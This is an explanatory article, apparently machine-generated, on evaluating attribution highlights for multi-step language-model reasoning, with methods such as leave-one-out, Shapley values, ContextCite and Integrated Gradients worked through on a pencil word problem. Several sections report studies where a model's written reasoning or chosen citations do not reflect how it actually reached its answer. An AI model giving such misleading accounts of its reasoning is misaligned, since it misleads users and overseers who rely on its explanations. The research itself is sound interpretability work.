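# Evaluating attribution-based explanations of multi-step reasoning in AI systems

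## How highlighted inputs can explain a chain of reasoning

An attribution-based explanation shows which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on when it produced an output. It is usually a highlight, which colours the influential words, table cells or image regions. Most highlights are based on attribution scores, numbers that measure how much each part of the input influenced a chosen output. The technique grew out of work on classifiers, which return one label for each input. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are harder to explain this way because they often write out several steps of reasoning before they answer. An explanation then has to show which inputs influenced each step and how those inputs affected the answer through the steps.

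*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) traces step-by-step explanations of reasoning back to the first expert systems, which applied explicit rules and could display the chain of rules behind a decision. Critics complained that these displays left out the system's goals and strategy. A more basic worry with language models is that the steps a model writes may not match the computation that produced its answer. Attribution addresses only part of that worry. It shows what a model used but not how the model processed it, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*.

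A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. It picks one, appends it, and starts again with a slightly longer text. If $x$ stands for the prompt (everything the model received before it began to generate) and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens it generates, the probability of the whole output is

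$$P(\text{output}) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and every token generated before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes each of these predictions as a small classification problem whose input keeps growing. This matters for explanation because, as Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, every generated token is an output when it appears and an input from then on. When a model generates its answer, its input therefore includes its own reasoning.

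A small word problem makes this concrete. The prompt contains four sentences of information and then asks how many pencils Ana has left.

- P1: "A box holds 12 pencils."
- P2: "Ana buys 3 boxes."
- P3: "The shop opens at nine."
- P4: "She gives away 6 pencils."

The model writes two steps and an answer.

- R1: "12 × 3 = 36."
- R2: "36 − 6 = 30."
- A: "30"

Steps R1 and R2 form the trace. A good highlight takes each line of the output in turn as the target to be explained. For R1, it marks P1 and P2, specifically the "12" and the "3". For R2, it marks P4 and the "36" that the model has just written. For the answer, it marks R2. Following these links backwards shows that the answer depends on P1, P2 and P4, and not on the shop's opening time.

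A highlight drawn straight from the answer to the prompt could miss nearly all of this. The number 30 is already at the end of R2, so the model only has to copy it, and P1's direct influence, meaning its effect on the answer with the steps held fixed, may be almost zero. Its total influence also includes whatever passes through the steps, which is large here because without P1 there is no 36. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that read images as well as text, makes the same distinction between evidence that acts directly and evidence that acts through intermediate reasoning. Walker and Ewetz object that existing methods add up the direct effects of the prompt and discard the influence of one generated token on another.

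In real traces, the balance between dependence on the prompt and dependence on earlier steps shifts as the reasoning proceeds. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) scored both for each step in four reasoning models in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Dependence on the prompt started high, fell early in the reasoning, and generally rose again somewhere past the middle. They interpret the late rise as the model returning to the question to check its answer, but leave this for later work to confirm. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that steps also differ in influence, with some sentences having an outsized effect on everything after them.

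All of this assumes that the model did the sum it wrote down, and it may not have. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. In 18 of 20 pairings of a model with a dataset, it changed in at most a fifth of cases. Replacing the reasoning with incorrect reasoning changed answers more often, and on one task, spotting anachronisms, it changed every model's answers more than half the time. Evidently, a model can have an answer available without its written reasoning and still follow incorrect reasoning when given it. The pencil problem is easy enough that a current model could well produce 30 without writing any steps. The written arithmetic therefore does not show whether A depends on R2, which has to be tested on the particular model.

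### Where highlights come from

Some highlights are computed from the model's behaviour or internals. The simplest method deletes P2, runs the model again over the rest of the text, and records how far the probability of "12 × 3 = 36" falls. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly, or attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token at a given layer.

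A model can also generate its own highlights. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then answer with matching tags wherever a fact recurred. On the pencil problem, such a model might tag "12 pencils" in P1 and reuse the tag on the 12 in R1. These tags are easy to produce and read, but they are generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they mark what influenced the steps.

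Wei and colleagues measured that gap. They asked models to rank the earlier parts of a text by importance to each later part, then removed the top-ranked parts and measured the drop in the probability of what followed. On a set of school-level maths problems, rankings computed by their own method scored 1.8 to 2.5 times as high as the rankings the models gave of their own traces. Some of that advantage is to be expected because their method, like the test, removes parts and measures the drop, but this similarity seems unlikely to explain all of it.

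In some systems, each step is a program with known inputs, so a reader can take the highlight directly from the step. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, Plan-of-SQLs, which answers questions about tables. A language model splits the question into small operations and translates each into a query in SQL, the standard database language. A database engine then runs the queries in order, each on the table produced by the last. For every step, the system colours the rows and columns involved yellow and the cells that meet the step's condition green. The developers call these explanations completely faithful, since the displayed steps are the ones that produced the answer. That is true of the execution, but the explanations don't show how the language model arrived at the plan, which remains opaque. If R1 were a line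 of code that multiplied two stored values, the highlight would identify the 12 and the 3 with certainty but would not show why the model chose to multiply.

### What the model used and what supports the claim

"Attribution" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the one above. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the two meanings corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, as a citation does, while contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to produce it. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, by how the output would differ if the model had never trained on a given document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the material a model receives along with a question,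 which is the sense that matters for highlights. A sentence's contributing sources depend on the particular model and response, whereas its corroborating sources are the same whichever model wrote it.

The difference is clearest when the model is wrong. Suppose it misreads P4 as a gift to Ana, adds 6 to 36, and answers 42. Nothing in the prompt supports 42, so a corroborative method may highlight nothing. A contributive method should highlight P4, the sentence the model misread, which is where anyone trying to fix the mistake would want to look.

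A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens to agree.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how often a model chooses its citations after settling on an answer. They had a model answer questions from five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article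 was still among the passages. The citation moved to the passage with the copied words for about 14 to 15 percent of sentences on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9 percent on a third, and 3 percent on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates count only the citations that four copied words could move, so they may miss others that were also chosen after the answer.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

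A highlight can be good in three ways. *Faithfulness* is how well its scores match what drives the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing or sensible it looks to people. *Usefulness* is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task. Sun (2026) calls this utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

Definitions of faithfulness differ slightly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. The second standard is easier to meet. One model might get 36 by recalling the product and another by adding 12 three times, and both would depend on P1 and P2 in the same way.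 Highlighting the prompt cannot show which method a model used, so it seems fairer to judge a highlight by the behavioural standard.

Each of the three qualities can occur without the other two, as some variations on the pencil problem show.

Suppose a quirk of training gives the full stop after P4 more influence on R2 than any word in the sentence. A faithful highlight would then mark the full stop. Readers would mistake this highlight for a malfunction and could make little use of it.

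Suppose the model saw this exact puzzle in training and produces 30 from memory. Highlighting P1, P2 and P4 would look correct but misrepresent how the model got its answer. It would also mislead anyone trying to predict what the model will do. If the puzzle were changed so that Ana bought 5 boxes, a reader who trusted the highlight would expect the model to answer 54, but it might still answer 30.

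A highlight can be useful without being true or convincing, though this is unusual. Suppose the model misreads P4 and answers 42, and a faulty scoring method highlights P3, which had no influence on the answer. The reader finds this absurd, does the sum by hand, and catches the error. In a more ordinary case, a small program matches the numbers in the steps to those in the prompt. Its highlights would look sensible and speed up checking, even though the program never examined the model.

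*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it. Such explanations are difficult to detect because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Sun notes that researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

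Three tests are common in this field. A *deletion test* removes inputs in order of attribution score and measures how fast the probability of the original output falls. In *forward simulation*, a person uses the explanation to predict what the model will output. In *verification*, a person uses the explanation to judge whether the model's answer is correct.

### Who needs the explanation

Which quality matters most depends on what the reader intends to do with the explanation. Čyras and colleagues recommend starting from the recipient's question, "What will I do with the explanation?", and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) likewise argues that the application should determine whether faithfulness or plausibility takes priority.

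Developers use highlights to decide what to fix. Nguyen gives the example of someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact. They need to know whether the fact came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, because they would fix a passage of the document in the first case and the way the model generates text in the second. If the pencil model had answered 27, a faithful mark on P3 would suggest that it had subtracted the nine in the shop's opening time, whereas a merely plausible mark on P4 would lead the developer to the wrong sentence.

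Auditors need to find out what actually caused an output, sometimes against the developer's interests. They may be looking for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful response, or for text that an attacker planted in a document to steer the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that their method can locate such planted text. In lending, US law requires a creditor that refuses a loan to send the applicant its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the regulation and its purpose require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.

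The case for faithfulness is less clear when a person only wants to know whether to accept an answer. A clinician who asks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence needs a faithful explanation. Someone checking that Ana has 30 pencils left could manage with highlights on the right sentences, however the model reached its answer. But people may rely on a neat highlight instead of checking the answer. In the experiment that Nguyen and colleagues ran with tagged answers, people verified answers about a quarter faster, but when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to make them think it was right.

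## Choosing what the highlights must explain

A classifier's highlights explain only its label, but with a language model, the analyst has to choose what the highlights explain. Someone who wants to know why the pencil model wrote "30" on its last line should get a highlight on R2, where the number already appeared. Someone who wants to know which facts in the prompt the answer depends on should get P1, P2 and P4. One scoring method can produce both highlights from the same text, and neither is a mistake. Comparing or testing them makes sense only once the analyst has stated which question each one answers.

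Nguyen proposes a standard way to state it, the Attribution Contract. It has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the number to explain, such as the probability of a token or the logarithm of that probability.
- Conditioning: what stays fixed. Fixed text remains in the model's input, but the method never varies it, so it cannot receive credit.
- Output: the token, step, answer or whole response to explain.
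- Process: how the model generates. Most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over many rounds, so an analyst could also ask which round settled the answer.
- Eligible features: the parts of the input that may receive credit.

### One translation, three highlights

Nguyen's example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French, and the model replies "Le chien est noir." The scoring method throughout is Integrated Gradients, which adds up how the score responds as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text.

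In the local next-token setting, the output is "noir", nothing stays fixed, and every earlier token can receive credit. Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which is reasonable because those words call for a masculine adjective.

In the prompt-conditioned setting, the output is still "noir", but "Le chien est" stays fixed and only words in the prompt can receive credit. The credit now concentrates on "black", the word that "noir" translates.

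In the whole-span setting, the output is the entire French sentence and only the prompt is eligible for credit. The score is the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. "Dog" should probably receive credit here too, because "chien" is now part of the output being explained.

The choice of output matters even more when the model reasons in steps. Suppose that deleting P1 from the pencil problem lowers the log-probability of R1 by 3, of R2 by 0.1 and of the answer by 0.01. P1 then scores 0.01 if the output is the answer alone and 3.11 if it is everything the model wrote. The larger figure does not measure P1's total influence on the answer. For example, if the model had remarked that the shop's opening time was irrelevant, P3 would score highly for the whole output because the remark depends on it, even though P3 would not affect the answer.

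The choice of which output to explain can change a research finding. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined whether models that relied more on the surrounding story were better at filling in a missing sentence. The link looked far stronger when the output to explain was the story's original sentence than when it was the sentence the model had written. This is probably because the study scored quality by overlap with the original sentence, so explaining that sentence made both the reliance measure and the quality score depend on it.

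### Credit on the model's own words

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the error of reading a local next-token highlight as an explanation of the prompt's role. In the summary with an invented fact, most of the credit for the invented word goes to the words just before it and little to the source document. A passage in the document may still account for the invention, because the highlight shows only which of the available tokens helped to predict the next one. Likewise, R2 may receive nearly all the credit for "30", although the model could not have written R2 without the facts in the prompt.

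Nguyen's remedy holds the model's earlier words fixed and gives credit only to the prompt. This works for "noir", which depends directly on "black", but less well for the pencil answer, because P1 has almost no direct influence on it. An explanation of multi-step reasoning also needs a way to pass credit through the steps, which Walker and Ewetz set out to provide.

Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on a small open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, as it answered 120 questions from a public dataset, to measure how much attribution the model's own words receive. In the local next-token setting, the model's own words received 29 percent of the attribution, the question 25 percent and the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10 percent. The remaining 36 percent went to markers that format the conversation, much of it to the marker that opens the text, which carries no content. Leaving the markers out of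 the tally would raise the share of the model's own words to about 45 percent.

These shares also depend on the length of the answer, which Nguyen capped at 16 tokens. The first generated token has no earlier output to credit, so the share on the model's own words starts at zero and can increase as the answer gets longer. But the prompt's share doesn't necessarily disappear in longer outputs. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) recomputed attribution token by token and found that the original text kept receiving a measurable share throughout generation.

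Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared how the method ranked the prompt's tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own words eligible or fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

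The first row shows that fixing the model's words removes their share of the credit and also changes how the parts of the prompt rank. In the local setting, the method starts from the blank and introduces the prompt and the model's words together. In the prompt-conditioned setting, the model's words are present from the start, so the method measures the prompt's effect against a different background.

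The other rows are more surprising, because all three scores describe the same token. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. It concerns that token alone, while the token's probability also falls when a rival gains. Probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, and their gradients differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p.$$

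The two gradients therefore rank the features identically at any single input. But Integrated Gradients sums gradients over many inputs between the blank and the real text, and the factor $p$ gives more weight to inputs where the model assigns the token a higher probability.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Changing the question in Nguyen's experiment reordered the tokens almost as much as changing the method did in that study, though the models and tasks differ. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that two methods explain the same score over the same units before treating a disagreement between them as real.

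Nguyen's figures come from one method and mainly one model. On that model, the scores often failed to add up to the change they were meant to explain, so numerical error may account for some of the reordering.

### Words, sentences or steps

Evaluators also have to choose how large each eligible feature should be. A restaurant example in *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows what coarse features can hide. CafGa is a tool that lets users cut a text into pieces of any size before scoring them. In the example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves beef but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the model correctly answers no.

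Scoring whole sentences ranked the two relevant ones highest, but each also contained other details, so the user could not tell whether the model had picked up that tartare was the only dish. The user then separated out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which received high scores, and the explanation's measured fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The fidelity measure removes the highest-scoring pieces first and tracks how far the prediction moves, then does the reverse, adding pieces to an empty text. It counts the share of words removed or added, because counting pieces would favour large ones.

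Some of that rise is built in, because once the decisive phrases stand alone, the test can remove them without also removing the rest of the sentence. Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge some circularity, since both the scores and the test come from altering the text. Their conclusion that the user confirmed the model's reasoning was correct seems too strong, because the scores show that the answer depended on those phrases but not how the model combined them.

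Finer units also take longer to score, and it isn't clear that people prefer them. Four machine-learning specialists compared explanations that CafGa's users had divided into units by hand with two automatic types, and chose the hand-divided ones 64 percent of the time. When *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) asked people to choose between sentences alone and a mixture of levels, 56 percent chose the mixture, which was not a statistically significant majority.

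The best unit may also depend on the scoring method. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, traced statements in long conversations back to their sources. When they scored text by its average attention weight, whole sentences recovered the annotated links better than single words. Attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words, and averaging over a sentence dilutes this effect. With AttnTrace, a method that samples different subsets of the text, words worked better. On one benchmark, using words raised the share of original sources found by 28 percentage points, but it required much more computation. The test covered only ten conversations from each of two benchmarks.

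An analyst who scores tokens but displays sentences must also decide how to combine the scores. *OmniTrace* (2026) adds them, so a passage's total is the same however the text is divided. Tang and colleagues instead give each turn of a conversation the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Suppose one turn has ten sentences scoring 0.02 each and another has a single sentence scoring 0.15. Adding ranks the long turn first, with 0.20, while taking the maximum ranks the short one first. Adding works better when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and taking the maximum works better when a long passage contains a single decisive fact.

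The natural unit for the model's own output is a step, but researchers don't agree on what counts as one. *TRACES* (2026) found that some split a trace into tokens or sentences, some split it at paragraph breaks or at special markers they prompt the model to insert, and others ask a model to split it. Paragraph breaks seemed the most common choice. Sentences can be too small for mathematics, where a single step may span several. In the pencil problem, each sentence holds one fact or one sum, so we lose little by using sentences throughout.

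### One trace or many

A model may reason differently each time it answers the same prompt. An analyst can explain either the one trace the model wrote or the range of traces it might have written.

Wei and colleagues explain the trace the model has already written. They remove one unit at a time and measure how the probability of the existing later text changes. This takes less compute because the model generates no new text, and the result applies to the steps the user saw. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims about a model's reasoning. They have the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times from a chosen point, partly because models often restate a removed idea.

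The two approaches can give different results when R1 is deleted from the pencil trace. With the later lines fixed, the 36 in R2 may become much less probable, which makes R1 look important. But if the model is free to continue, it may write "3 boxes of 12 make 36" and still answer 30, so R1 looks unnecessary. Both results are correct, because R1 supported this particular R2 but the model had other ways to reach 30.

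Macar and colleagues are right about general claims, such as the claim that a model tends to answer correctly because it writes out its sums. But for someone checking a single answer, it is reasonable to explain the trace that produced it. One drawback of using fixed text is that the original R1 would lose probability if swapping P1 and P2 led the model to prefer "3 × 12 = 36", even though the sum had not changed.

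The choice can also be implicit in the scoring method. For each altered prompt, CafGa requests ten new responses and counts how many meet a criterion, such as containing "no". Its highlights therefore explain how often the model's responses meet that criterion, not why it wrote one particular response. Under Nguyen's rule, a test of highlights that explain a particular response has to re-score that response, because generating a new one changes what the test measures.

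### A specification for the pencil problem

The pencil problem needs two specifications, one for the links between lines and one for the highlight on the prompt.

| Choice | Direct influence | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of the target line as written, averaged over its tokens | The same, with credit also passing through R1 and R2 |
| Fixed | The question and any formatting markers | The question and any formatting markers |
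| Output | R1, R2 and A, each in turn | A |
| Process | Left to right, one token at a time | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | All earlier lines, including the model's own | P1 to P4 |
| Unit | Sentence | Sentence |
| Traces | This one only | This one only |

Averaging over tokens, as Wei and colleagues do, stops a long line from scoring higher just because it is long. The table does not specify how to compute the scores or what, if anything, should replace a deleted sentence.

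A deletion test of the total-influence highlight removes sentences from the prompt and re-scores the original text of R1, R2 and A together. If the test re-scored only A, even a correct highlight on P1 would appear to fail, because R2 would still be in place.

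## Scoring how much each input influenced one step

Once an analyst has settled what to explain and which inputs can receive credit, the remaining task is to compute the scores. Take R1, "12 × 3 = 36.", as the target, and call its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$. The number to explain is the average log-probability the model assigns to those tokens after a prompt $x$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

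R1 is the first line of the trace, so the prompt's direct and total influence on it are the same. For R2 and the answer, the methods below measure only direct influence.

### Removing one input at a time

Leave-one-out scores each unit by how far $f$ falls without it:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with unit $i$ missing. If $f$ is −0.1 for the full prompt and −2.6 without P2, P2 scores 2.5. The pencil problem takes five runs of the model, one on the full prompt and one for each missing sentence. The model only re-scores text that already exists, so the analyst needs nothing beyond its probabilities.

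The amount of computation grows with the number of units, which becomes a problem for long documents scored word by word. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces it by scoring text hierarchically and by using a smaller model in place of the one under study. Scores from smaller substitutes match the original model's scores less closely.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. In the pencil prompt, deleting P2 removes both the purchase and the name that "She" in P4 refers to, so some of P2's score for R2 may arise because it is no longer clear who gave the pencils away.

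### Two sentences with the same fact

A more serious failure occurs when the prompt states the same fact twice. Suppose it also contains P5: "Each box has a dozen pencils." The model can then write R1 from either P1 or P5. Suppose also that, with P2 still in the prompt, $f$ rises by 3 when the prompt contains P1, P5, or both.

| Sentences present | Rise in $f$ |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| P1 only | 3 |
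| P5 only | 3 |
| Both | 3 |

Deleting either P1 or P5 from the full prompt changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both sentences a score of zero, although the model could not have done the sum without at least one of them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every order in which the sentences could be added. If P1 goes in first, it raises $f$ by 3 and P5 then adds nothing. If P5 goes in first, the amounts are reversed. The average is 1.5 each, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 3. For a set $N$ of units, the general formula is

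$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what unit $i$ adds to a set $S$ of units already present, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values can give a fact less credit when the input states it twice. Suppose P2 can receive credit as well, and R1 needs P2 plus at least one of P1 and P5. Of the six possible orders, P2 completes the necessary information in four, and P1 and P5 each complete it in one. P2 therefore scores 2, and the others score 0.5 each. P1 and P2 would have scored 1.5 each without the duplicate. Stating the box size twice has reduced its combined credit from 1.5 to 1, even though the model needs that fact as much as before.

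Exact Shapley values also require a run for every possible subset of the units, which means 16 runs for four sentences but about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98, so in practice analysts approximate the values. Bau Lab's notes raise another doubt, citing 2024 research showing that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot represent purely additive functions. Shapley values still have meaning, because the formula applies to any function, but the sum of several sentences' scores may not predict what would happen if all of them were removed.

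### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, removes many units at once. Each unit has a one-in-two chance of disappearing in each run. The method records which units remained as a list $v$ of ones and zeros, along with the probability $p$ of the original text. It then fits a linear model that predicts the result from the list:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w \cdot v_i + b - g(v_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|, \qquad g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

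The weight $w_j$ is the attribution score of unit $j$. The transformation $g$ maps probabilities from between 0 and 1 to the whole number line, which suits a linear model better. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero.

That penalty reduces the number of runs the method needs, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 99. The same runs can also be used to explain any other statement in the response.

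ContextCite can identify several facts that a model has combined. When Llama-3-70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, ContextCite gave the highest score, 7.96, to a passage about the album and the second highest, 5.17, to a passage listing the artists he had worked with.

In the duplicate example, a linear model fitted to all four cases without the penalty gives P1 and P5 1.5 each, the same as their Shapley values. But its prediction is off by 0.75 in every case, because no linear model can fit "either one is enough". With five copies of the fact, each would get only about 0.19, compared with a Shapley value of 0.6. All five would be missing in only one run in 32 on average, so a small sample could easily miss the one case that shows the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat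 the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few removals left out of the fit, which seems a sensible precaution whenever a prompt is repetitive.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this method's scores predicted the effects of removal less well for words than for sentences, and that scoring words could need more runs. This is because words depend on each other more strongly, and a statement may rely on many of them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) nevertheless applies almost the same method to individual tokens.

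ContextCite is based on LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. Removing half the prompt at random produces texts very unlike the one the model read. Removing only a few units keeps the text natural, but it can't reveal the influence of a fact that appears in more units than were removed, because a copy always remains.

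### Replacing or cutting off text

Another way to avoid gaps in the prompt is to put something plausible in them. ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed for generative models, fills them with words predicted by RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to guess missing words. It starts with random scores and repeats a short loop:

1. Choose 30 percent of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's guesses.
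2. Measure the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token.
3. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from the rest.
4. Rescale the scores so that they are positive and sum to 1.

The loop stops when replacing the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the target among the model's top three predictions. A token replaced alongside an important one gains undeserved credit in that round, but repeated random choices tend to even this out. On six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, the loop ran about 110 to 360 times on average for each target token. With random words instead of RoBERTa's guesses, it took thousands of rounds. Even with RoBERTa's guesses, explaining a step of several tokens could therefore take thousands of runs.

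Replacing a token measures something slightly different from deleting it. If RoBERTa turns "12 pencils" into "10 pencils", the model has a conflicting fact instead of a missing one. If RoBERTa predicts "12", nothing changes and the token looks unimportant in that round. The final rescaling is another complication, because it makes the scores sum to 1 even when the target barely depends on the prompt.

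Context length probing cuts the text off instead. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, give the model only the last $c$ tokens before the target, then lengthen this window one token at a time. They compare the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary with those it makes when it sees the longest context:

$$D_c = \sum_{w} P_{\max}(w) \log \frac{P_{\max}(w)}{P_c(w)}.$$

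This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A token's score is the fall in $D_c$ when the window grows to include it. In a story about an owl that swoops into a dining room, "owl" and "swoop" had some of the highest scores for the word "birds" at the end of "mortally afraid of birds".

Running the model once per token of the document gives the scores for every target in it. But Cífka and Liutkus warn that these scores measure only what a token adds to the text after it. If P5 came at the end of the pencil prompt, the window would reach it before P1, and P5 would receive all the credit. The scores also reflect changes across the whole vocabulary, so a token can score highly because it changes the probabilities of other tokens, even if it doesn't make the "36" that the model wrote any more likely. For model-generated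 text, Cífka and Liutkus suggest a score based on the generated token instead.

### When the model returns only text

Many commercial models don't reveal the probability of a given text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* introduces MExGen, a method that can still explain these models by using a *scalarizer*, a function that turns an output into a number. When probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the same average log-probability as $f$ above. Even then, the analyst may need probabilities for the entire vocabulary, because some services return only a short list of likely tokens, and removing an important sentence can push the original words off that list.

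When only the model's text output is available, the model generates a new response to each altered prompt, and the scalarizer measures how close that response is to the original one. Some scalarizers compare numerical representations of the two texts. Another uses a second model to estimate the probability of the original response given the new one, and another tests whether one text logically implies the other.

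These substitutes give noticeably different results from log-probability. On a summarization task, the rankings from five text-only scalarizers correlated with the log-probability ranking at 0.43 to 0.58. BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, was among the closest.

Similarity scores seem particularly risky for arithmetic. If the model wrote "10 × 3 = 30." after losing P1, the new line would look much like R1, even though every number except the 3 had changed. For steps like this, comparing the numbers directly would probably work better than using a general similarity score.

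MExGen also addresses long prompts. It first scores large units, such as sentences, then splits only the most influential ones into phrases or words and scores the mixture again. A unit qualifies for splitting if it is among the top $k$ and its score $\xi_s$, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, passes a threshold $\varphi$:

$$2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1 \;\geq\; \varphi.$$

For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word would need 800 altered prompts. Scoring whole sentences first takes 40. Splitting the two highest-scoring sentences into words leaves 38 sentences and 40 words to score, which takes another 78 prompts, for a total of 118.

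MExGen can compute scores with leave-one-out or two alternatives, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear model but removes only a few units at a time, and uses perhaps five or ten altered prompts per unit where LIME would use thousands. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing only a unit and some of its neighbours. In the deletion tests, leave-one-out performed almost as well as both. However, it is weak in a coarse-to-fine search because two sentences that repeat a fact may both score near zero in the first round, and MExGen would then never score the smaller units within them.

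### Using gradients

Someone who has the model's weights can avoid most of these repeated runs by using gradients. Gradient × input takes each number in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token, and multiplies it by the gradient of $f$ for that number:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. Computing the scores takes one forward pass to compute $f$ and one backward pass to compute the gradients, regardless of the prompt's length.

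Gradient × input can miss an input that mattered, because $f$ may be flat at the input's actual value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there. Moving from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of zero. A model that is almost certain of "36" may behave similarly, because small changes to "12" barely affect its confidence.

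Their solution was Integrated Gradients, which replaces the single gradient with its average along the straight line from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores satisfy the completeness identity:

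$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

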